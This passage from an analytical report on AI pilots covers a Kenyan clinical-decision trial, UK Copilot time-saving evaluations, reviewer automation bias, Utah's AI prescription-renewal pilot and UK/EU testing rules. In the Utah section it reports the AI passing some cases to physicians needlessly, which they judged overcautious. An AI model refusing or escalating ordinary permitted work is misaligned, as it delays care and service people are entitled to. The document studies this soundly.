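### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool even though slightly more of its patients had a treatment failure. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. That gives 102 ÷ 4,591, or 0.0222, with the tool and 94 ÷ 4,560, or 0.0206, without it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool. The adjusted ratio comes from a statistical model that largely removes the effect of differences between clinics and between officers.

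The adjustment matters because the groups were spread very unevenly. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients were in the control group and only 90 in the AI group. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If failures are more common at clinics where the AI group was large, the tool will look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
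|---|---|---|
| Clinic with easier cases | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Clinic with harder cases | 24 of 400 (6.0%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 48 of 1,200 (4.0%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group attend the clinic with harder cases. Comparing patients within each clinic would give an odds ratio of about 0.74.

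This is probably what happened at Penda, but Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or give the number of failures at each clinic. A few officers with unusually difficult patients could also have contributed. With only about six officers per clinic, a random draw across the whole network can easily leave one clinic with officers mostly from one group. Penda had avoided this in the first study by splitting the officers within each clinic.

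The model's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be, because models of this kind pull each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted ratio is still the better guide, but it is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.55 to 1.08. A value of 1 means no effect, so the trial is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues translate this into a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. NPR reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. It left out the raw rates, so readers were unlikely to realize that the AI group had eight more failures than the control group.

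### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 80 percent power to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

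The 7.85 reflects the 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance threshold. With rates of 2 and 1 percent, the formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra one adds less information than a patient of a different officer would. The planners multiplied the number by 1.5 to account for this, and also allowed for losing 10 percent of patients. That makes about 7,700 patients across both groups, and they aimed for 9,000.

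The difference between the two rates is squared in the formula, so a smaller benefit takes far more patients to detect. On the same assumptions:

| Failure rate with the tool, if it is 2% without | Chance that a trial of this size detects the benefit | Patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 7,700 |
| 1.5% | 32% | 36,000 |
| 1.75% | 11% | 154,000 |

The last row is roughly what one would expect from the first study. If treatment failures fell by the same 13 percent as treatment errors, the rate would go from 2 percent to about 1.75 percent, and the trial had about one chance in nine of detecting that drop. The main problem was the assumption that the tool might halve the failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower failure rate than they had anticipated, but the rate in the control group was 2.0 percent, exactly as planned.

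Rare harms are even harder to detect. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalised. Detecting a 25% reduction in such rare events would take about 120,000 patients, even before adjusting for patients who share an officer. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also give a figure of more than 100,000, and Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, told NPR it would take about 139,000. The organisers decided not to extend the trial.

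The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which took part in the research, announced that the tool was safe, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of the trial's 33 serious events to AI Consult. By the rule of three, though, finding no such events among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a rate of one in 1,560, or about 250 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Agweyu and colleagues also warn against reading the result as proof that the two groups were equally safe.

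### Leaks between the groups

A comparison is also weaker if the control group gets some of the benefit. Some control officers briefly had access to AI Consult because of a wrong setting in the record system, and the trial recorded 45 violations. That is fewer than 1 percent of the control group's patients, so it is very unlikely to have changed the outcome. But it shows why organisers should log who actually has access to a tool rather than assume the settings are correct.

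Less visible spillover between the groups may have mattered more. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk about cases. In the first study, one clinician had noticed better notes having "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The trial also began only four days after that study ended, and Penda has little more than 100 clinical officers, so some of the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they kept the habits they had learned from it, the trial would have understated the benefit of introducing the tool for the first time.

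### Good advice that officers did not follow

The six family physicians on the trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The tool was fairly reliable by their ratings, which judged about 92 percent of the advice good and 4 percent bad.

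Officers fully followed 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in 284 cases. This is probably one reason the better advice did so little for patients, and no test of the tool's output alone could have revealed it. The first study used coaching and rankings to encourage use of AI Consult, but the trial added no incentives, so its result is closer to what an ordinary clinic would get.

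### A missed benefit or none that matters

AI Consult may have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. The adjusted estimate is favourable, the officers' diagnoses and plans improved in both studies, and any spillover between the groups would have hidden part of the effect. Penda already audited its officers and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement than at a weaker clinic. Two weeks may also be too short to see the benefit of a correct diabetes diagnosis, for example.

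The other reading is that the tool improves notes but doesn't help patients in any way that matters. There were treatment errors in about half of the visits in the first study, but treatment failed in only about 2 percent of visits in the trial. The two studies used different measures, but the gap is so wide that most of the errors must be harmless, at least for two weeks. Many of Penda's patients have infections that clear up anyway. On this view, cutting errors by 13 percent mostly means cutting harmless ones, and two studies covering almost 50,000 visits in total have not shown a significant benefit to patients.

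The evidence doesn't settle whether there is a benefit, but it rules out the large one the planners had hoped for, because a halving of the odds lies outside the confidence interval. I lean towards a small benefit, mainly because fewer wrong medicines should help some people.

Penda doesn't need to be certain that the tool prevents failures, because the model costs only $0.04 per patient. At the trial's central estimate of five failures prevented per 1,000 patients, each costs $8 to prevent. If the tool prevents none, Penda has still paid very little for better notes. Officers with the tool also prescribed antibiotics that cost $0.15 less per patient, although the researchers looked for this saving only after the trial.

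Officers' time could be the bigger expense. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, while in the trial both groups had a median of 11 minutes. A clinic with a long queue would want to know which result to expect. A hospital in a richer country has another reason to run its own comparison, because care there may already be so good that the tool adds less, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

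### Time saved in government offices

Office pilots often have no outcome as definite as a patient's recovery, so organisers ask staff how much time they saved. The UK government did this on a large scale in trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Teams. Copilot does many jobs, so the trials were not strictly sector pilots, but they show how a claimed benefit changes with the method used to measure it.

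The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 staff in 12 organisations who had the assistant from October to December 2024. It reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, based on a survey that 7,115 users answered. Respondents chose from ranges between less than five minutes and more than an hour. The analysts used the midpoint of each range except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group, and nobody timed users' work. The Government Digital Service cautioned readers to consider such figures alongside other research on their real value, but Microsoft promoted the result as cutting time spent on admin by almost two weeks a year.

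People are not good at this kind of estimate, as the time logs in Stanford's pilot showed.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same experiment with 1,000 licences and looked more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked users to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts then made an adjustment. If someone had thrown the output away, or had done the task only because Copilot was there, they counted the time spent as a loss. Some of the savings shrank a great deal:

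| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. They also made slides faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for the others. In Excel they took longer, at 25 minutes against 20.5, and did worse work, although the diaries had shown a time saving for data analysis. Each group had only two or three people, so one skilled Excel user could have produced that result. The observations are therefore weak evidence of Copilot's effect, but they give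 a reason to be cautious about the diaries.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. The headline of Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported this as "no productivity improvement", which is a different claim. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the analysts had collected little data on it. The department also warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments, which had different aims and methods. Its evaluation therefore doesn't refute the 26-minute figure, though it gives good reasons not to take it at face value.

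A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group. It compares survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence, adjusts for differences such as grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimates a saving of 19 minutes a day. This is better evidence, but the answers were still self-reported, and the licences had gone to volunteers, who may already have been quicker at writing emails, and to people whose colleagues had nominated them.

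HMRC, the UK tax authority, took part in the cross-government experiment. It has meanwhile bought 32,000 Microsoft Copilot licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*.

The Department for Business and Trade could have run a fairer test. It gave about 30 percent of its licences to randomly chosen staff. At the same time, it could have randomly chosen a second group to go without licences and set both groups the same timed tasks.

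## Human oversight during a pilot

A trial with a comparison group measures what staff and a system achieve together. If staff are catching the system's mistakes, their checking accounts for part of any good result, and the deployer will lose that part if it later cuts back on checking. A pilot therefore has to measure how well staff catch mistakes as well as how well the system performs.

### Approving, sampling and stopping

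"Human oversight" can mean approving each output before it takes effect, checking a sample of outputs afterwards, or having the power to stop the system.

Approval protects the individual, because a doctor can refuse to sign a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. Sampling takes less work, but patients in the sample may have taken the pills before anyone checks the prescriptions. The power to stop the system protects everyone at once, but only if the person who holds it hears about problems. Smart Check, for example, ended because the pilot's results reached an alderman who could end it.

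An organisation can be good at correcting an AI system's individual errors but bad at keeping track of them. Doctors on a ward might delete the same kind of invented allergy from AI-drafted notes 50 times in a month without anyone counting the corrections. No wrong note would reach a patient's record, but the hospital would never learn that the software had a fault.

### When a reviewer adds safety

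Reviewers need enough time to read the output, and they need information that did not come from the system. A doctor who sees only an AI summary can't tell that it left out the patient's kidney disease. Reviewers also need the skill to recognise an error and the authority to reject an output even when that slows everyone down.

Reviewers have to disagree with the system sometimes. If they approve 5,000 outputs in a row, either the system made no mistakes or the reviewers missed them, and it is impossible to tell which from the approvals alone. Frequent disagreement doesn't guarantee good review either. Clinical officers in Kenya fully followed only one in five of AI Consult's red alerts, although physicians judged most of the advice to be good.

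Automation bias can undermine a reviewer who meets all the other conditions. Someone who has read 500 correct summaries has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and will probably read it faster. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and makes an error in 1 percent of them. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors at first and 40 percent a year later:

| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
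|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A year later, same tool | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A year later, tool with half the errors | 50 | 20 | 30 |

With the same tool, reviewers miss three times as many errors after a year. Even if the developer halves the tool's error rate in that time, they miss more errors than at the start. If reviewers object only to real errors, their rate of agreement with the tool rises from 99.2 to 99.6 percent over the year, so a manager who watches that figure will think that things have improved.

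MHRA drew a similar lesson from the second phase of the AI Airlock. It concluded that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because people may check a device less closely when it keeps being right. TORTUS's high accuracy on individual pieces of text prompted part of this discussion. The finding is workshop participants' judgement, and the Airlock did not measure a decline in reviewers' attention, but the effect is plausible enough that deployers should look for it.

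The participants considered two signs that a deployer could track: how long clinicians spend on each output and how much they edit it. Both are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If average review time falls from 90 seconds to 30, the clinicians may have become careless or may have learned where the mistakes usually are. Similarly, they may make fewer edits because they have stopped paying attention or because the tool has improved. A more direct check is to plant known errors in a few outputs and count how many the clinicians find, with a safeguard that removes any they miss before a patient is affected.

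Deployers may also reduce oversight on purpose. Participants in one Airlock workshop discussed whether the developer of the skin-lesion tool DeepX could agree in advance on a plan for clinicians to confirm fewer of its results at each stage. Utah has written such a plan into an agreement with a company.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that renews prescriptions. In the US, a patient who has run out of authorised refills usually needs a clinician to renew the prescription, even if the treatment has not changed for years. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor, and that doctors are not paid for renewing prescriptions by email. Mello thought the Utah pilot should be analysed carefully rather than dismissed outright.

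Utah and Doctronic signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months, during which the state does not enforce certain licensing rules against the company. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and promised to publish the findings.

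A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the names match.
2. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a database of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests.
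4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including asthma inhalers, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment. According to the state's later memorandum, the list also leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Patients can ask for a human review at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

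### The stages of review

Physicians do less checking as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
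| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year. The agreement requires physicians to review all cases in phase two, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check on 10 percent of them.

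The agreement names the benchmarks but sets no pass marks. Patient numbers are the only figures that separate one phase from the next. State officials have since said that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it leaves phase one. That leaves them to decide, after seeing the results, how much agreement is enough.

Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, and then on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, but it is a rough filter, because a system with a true disagreement rate of 2 percent would pass about 44 percent of the time. Lenient reviewers also make it easier for a company to pass. The thresholds do at least commit the state to a standard before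 anyone has an interest in lowering it.

Neither scheme reviews enough patients to detect rare harm. Even if there were no serious errors among the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases, the true rate could still be about one in 400, by the rule of three. Phase three would rely on sampling. If the system issued 10,000 renewals in a month and ten were dangerous, a 5 percent sample would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent sample about 35 percent of the time.

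Other reports could fill some of that gap. Each month Doctronic must tell the state how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the system agreed. It must also supply its physicians' observations and a random selection of redacted excerpts from successful and unsuccessful cases. It has to report any complaint, and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That condition could leave some harms unreported, since a patient who has a bleed at home may go to a hospital where no one has heard of Doctronic.

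### The first results

After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and no report of a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians, none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team found possible weaknesses under hostile use, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit because it had left most of that measurement to the later phases.

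The state published five months of results in May 2026. The percentages in Fierce Healthcare and in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* have different denominators, so they are easier to follow as shares of the same 100 requests:

| Outcome | Of every 100 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| The first physician agreed | 66 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second thought renewal appropriate | 4 |
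| Neither physician agreed | 2 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **28** |
| The physician agreed that this was necessary | 19 |
| The physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

Physicians reportedly agreed with 91 percent of recommended renewals, or 97 percent after a second opinion. Neither article gives the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If 250 patients had made one request each, the 91 percent would be based on 180 recommendations, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 94 percent.

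The state welcomed the overcaution. The office wrote in its data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, was more eager to do so, and told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning changed only the nine overcautious decisions in every 100, the AI would recommend 81 renewals instead of 72. It might also lead the AI to approve some of the 19 cases that did need a physician. Physicians would then have to measure the agreement rate again, because the published rate applies to the system before the change. Mello similarly warned, TechTarget reports, that vendors may change an accepted tool significantly without facing the scrutiny it had at the start.

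### What agreement can show

If the AI had often recommended obviously dangerous renewals, physicians would probably have objected to more than 9 percent of the renewals it recommended. The results are therefore evidence against frequent, obvious errors, but they are much weaker evidence that the AI could work without physicians.

The physicians were reviewing decisions that the AI had already made. A physician who sees "renew" next to a patient's answers is likely to look for a reason to refuse, and to approve if nothing stands out, while one who sees only the answers has to work out what to do. The two may reach different conclusions about a borderline case. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how often this happens, because agreement goes up both when the AI is right and when the reviewer defers to it.

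The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake. Comparing their decisions therefore tests the AI's decision but leaves its interview mostly untested, although reviewers are also supposed to assess the quality of history-taking under the pilot agreement. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they may have had a reason to be lenient.

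The 97 percent figure is also weak because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either approved it. The second review could therefore only raise the score. If two physicians each objected to 9 percent of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99.2 percent of them, but both would approve only 82.8 percent. The share of Doctronic's renewals that both physicians would approve is unknown, because no second physician reviewed the ones the first accepted.

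The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, makes a better argument: physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If doctors differ about one renewal in ten, it would be unreasonable to expect the AI to agree with them every time. But the comparison is fair only if each physician decides without seeing the AI's recommendation or the other physician's decision. The slides give no figures and don't describe the method.

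The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a letter to the board on 25 June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use, and asked for evidence on whether it misses clinically significant problems. It also raised concerns about automation bias. One practical test would be to have outside physicians question a random sample of patients themselves, with access to their medical records, and decide before seeing the AI's decision. The state has started a third-party evaluation, which at least addresses the objection that Doctronic was evaluating its own work.

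### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April to recommend that it suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state declined the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, some of which the state adopted. They did not claim to have consulted the board beforehand, but promised to involve it more in future. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

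The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, because otherwise a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials answered that the AI must ask about the same things, that a physician must still see patients regularly, and that a physician approves every renewal during phase one. The board also suspected that financial motives had overridden safety, and officials replied that the state had no interest in any company's profits.

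The state let the pilot continue mainly because physicians approve renewals in phase one, which is a good reason not to suspend it immediately. If the reviewers are attentive, a patient in phase one is at least as well protected as one whose doctor approves a refill between appointments. But this doesn't address the board's concern about phase three, when most renewals will reach the pharmacy without a physician having seen them. Those patients will depend on the AI's own assessment, and the state will be relying on phase one to find out whether that assessment is good enough. It can't learn much about this from phase one if the reviewers rely mainly on the AI's interview for information.

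The board could only recommend suspension, because its role is advisory, as the Participation Council's was in Amsterdam. The office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

### Access to health records

Two weeks later, on 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's electronic health record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record may also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. It might reveal a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient who is asking for more antidepressants.

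The office considered three options: bar Doctronic from renewing a prescription without either the record or a free video appointment, have it recommend both to patients and note their reasons if they declined, or leave the pilot unchanged. It chose the recommendation, mainly because much ordinary prescribing also happens without a full record. Emergency doctors and telehealth services often work without one, and without the prescriber's authorisation a Utah pharmacist may supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed. A strict rule could also exclude the people the pilot is meant to help, since an estimated 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

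This is a reasonable challenge to the board, whose letter describes how clinicians ought to handle refills. The office says that in practice a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with limited attention to each, but it admits that precise national data are lacking. Doctronic could help supply them by having the same physicians assess a sample of ordinary renewals from Utah clinics, which would give the pilot the comparison group it needs.

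The memorandum also contains the best arguments against its recommendation. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient, while Doctronic's AI can rely only on a text conversation. The office concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

The office replies that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. This is only partly convincing, because the memorandum itself gives metformin and statins, both on the list, as examples of drugs for which recent blood tests are relevant. The office also relies on physicians approving every renewal in phase one, but they can't notice information that is only in a record they don't have, and the approval requirement ends with that phase.

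The office did tighten the rules for the drugs that worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards:

- It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.
- For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days.
- It wanted to bar the AI from renewing short courses of steroids, and to require regular physician visits for patients who take prednisone long term.
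- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice. The state's slides list one drug removed, improved requirements on health records and clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot. The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but doctors' criticism led to specific safeguards that the original review had missed. The blood tests and physician visits are the part of the plan most likely to protect patients in phase three, because they provide new information at fixed times whether or not the AI detects a problem.

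### Later in 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. The original agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, alongside Legion, Nolla and August AI.

By then Utah had added three pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case in the acne pilot. They have more to check there than in Doctronic's pilot, because a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, whereas a first prescription depends on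 a diagnosis that the AI may suggest before any clinician has made one.

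## Accountability and the people affected

A physician who checks an AI system's prescriptions may miss a dangerous one, and then somebody has to answer for the harm. In a pilot it can be hard to tell who, because a developer, a deployer, an outside tester and a regulator may all have had a part in it. Accountability comes down to three questions:

1. Who must explain the decision to the person it affected?
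2. Who must put the harm right?
3. Who can face a penalty, and who can impose it?

One form of accountability doesn't guarantee another. A hospital may give a patient a full and honest explanation but no compensation, and a regulator may fine a bank without any of the money reaching its customers.

### One wrong message

Suppose a bank tries out an AI assistant on 5,000 customers who are behind on their loans. The assistant tells one of them, Dana, that pausing her payments for three months will not affect her credit record. But the bank reports such pauses to credit agencies, and a landlord later rejects Dana's rental application. A software company built the assistant on another firm's LLM, a specialist firm tested it, and the bank's regulator knew about the trial.

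Perhaps only the developer can find the technical cause, but Dana has no contract with the developer, which may not even help the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, heard many complaints about this when it consulted on live trials of AI. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, and that they update large models without users noticing.

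The bank chose the task and the customers, supplied the policy documents and sent the message in its own name, so it is the natural party to explain the error and compensate Dana. A useful explanation would record Dana's question, the documents the assistant looked up, the version of the model and its instructions, and whether anyone reviewed the reply. Without that record, the bank might ask the assistant the same question, get the right answer and conclude that Dana had misread the message.

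Some respondents to the FCA's consultation argued that consistently good results might be enough assurance even if nobody can explain a model's workings step by step. That is reasonable for a bank deciding whether to adopt the assistant, but Dana can't learn from a 98 percent success rate why she got the wrong advice.

The tester can explain which cases it tried. If those cases included only customers who were up to date with their payments, the bank should have seen the gap before the trial began. Testers normally answer to whoever hired them, so Dana would probably struggle to claim against this one. The regulator can penalise the bank, but if it helped plan the trial, it may be in the awkward position of disciplining the bank for an error the regulator's own staff did not foresee.

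Compensation also depends on somebody noticing the error. If the assistant misadvises 2 percent of the 5,000 customers, most of those 100 people will not know that the advice was wrong. If ten complain and the bank compensates only them, the other 90 get nothing. When one customer reports an error, the bank should search all the trial's messages for the same mistake.

### Existing rules in full

The FCA's programme for such trials, AI Live Testing, leaves the existing rules in place, and two of them matter most to Dana. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers personally answerable for their part of the business, and the FCA can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Dana could complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service,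 which can order compensation, just as she could if an employee had written the message.

Firms in the programme get help from the FCA and from Advai, a London AI-testing company that had responded to the consultation. *AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) lists the programme's three phases as discovery, framework validation and system testing, the last of which includes a shared evaluation. Like Singapore's assurance pilot, the programme tests the whole application, not just the LLM. It also looks at the role of human reviewers.

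The FCA announced seven firms for the first group, and the FCA (2026) later named eight for the second:

| Start | Firms | Uses under test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, help with spending and saving |
| April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS | Investment support, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detection of money laundering, identity checks |

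The FCA expects the second group to finish by the end of 2026 and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

The consultation drew 67 responses, 15 of them from firms the FCA regulates. Respondents welcomed live testing as a way to get past trials that show technical promise but never lead to use. They also wanted help deciding when a system is ready. They asked whether 90 percent accuracy is enough or it must reach 95 percent, and whether a system should match human staff or clearly outperform them.

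Many of their other worries concerned accountability. Some firms struggle to decide who is responsible for a model once it is running. A few respondents pointed out that nobody knows exactly what "reasonable steps" means for AI, so senior managers hold back for fear of personal consequences. One firm had noticed that colleagues expect an AI system to be nearly perfect, even where a human could not be. Uncertainty about liability also discourages firms from using AI where it could directly affect consumers. Because suppliers disclose so little, firms tend to use models they built themselves.

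These responses are better evidence of what the industry wants than of what customers need. The other 52 came from organisations the FCA does not regulate, including consultancies, AI companies and compliance software firms that could sell services to the programme's participants. Civil society groups also responded, but the 34 respondents that agreed to be named include no debt charity or national consumer group.

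On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), the guidance on good and poor practice that it had promised for that year. The guidance, updated on 1 December, draws partly on AI Live Testing. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). It also warns firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). Because the guidance came out before the evaluation, outsiders cannot yet check the FCA's lessons from live testing against published results.

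The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will probably stay as they are. The Mills Review, which the FCA set up to study AI in retail finance, leaves both unchanged, although the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the group's members want worked examples, particularly for supply chains that include unregulated technology companies, while others want clarification only where there is evidence of a problem.

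This arrangement protects customers, who keep all their rights when their bank runs a trial. But banks may avoid trials that would have helped customers, because they cannot tell in advance what the regulator will accept.

### Waived enforcement

Some services would break the law by operating, so a regulator that wants them tested has to set some rules aside. Utah did this when it agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic.

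A waiver removes a penalty when the system is least proven. In return, the regulator gets to see how the service works and can threaten to end the agreement, which may worry a small company more than a fine years later. A state can waive the penalty for practising without a licence and still leave patients free to sue the company for compensation over a harmful prescription. The agreement should state that patients keep this right, because a company can try to exclude its liability in its terms of service, as Doctronic did.

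A few respondents to the FCA's consultation asked for a narrower measure, a "safe harbour" for firms that share what they learn in live testing, including their failures. Dana's bank would be more willing to report 100 wrong messages if the report did not lead straight to a fine. But the FCA should offer that protection only to firms that also compensate affected customers. Otherwise the regulator would learn about the error and the bank would avoid a penalty, but the customers would still bear the loss.

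### Terms set by statute

Articles 57 to 61 of the EU's AI Act set the terms for live trials. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, amended several of them. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to have a regulatory sandbox running, a year longer than before, and the EU's AI Office may set up its own. The rules for testing outside a sandbox have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

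The terms depend on where the company runs the test:

| | In a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company and the authority agree a plan | The authority approves a plan; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out |
| Time limit | "A limited time" | Six months, with one possible extension of six months |
| Damage to others | The company is liable | The company is liable |
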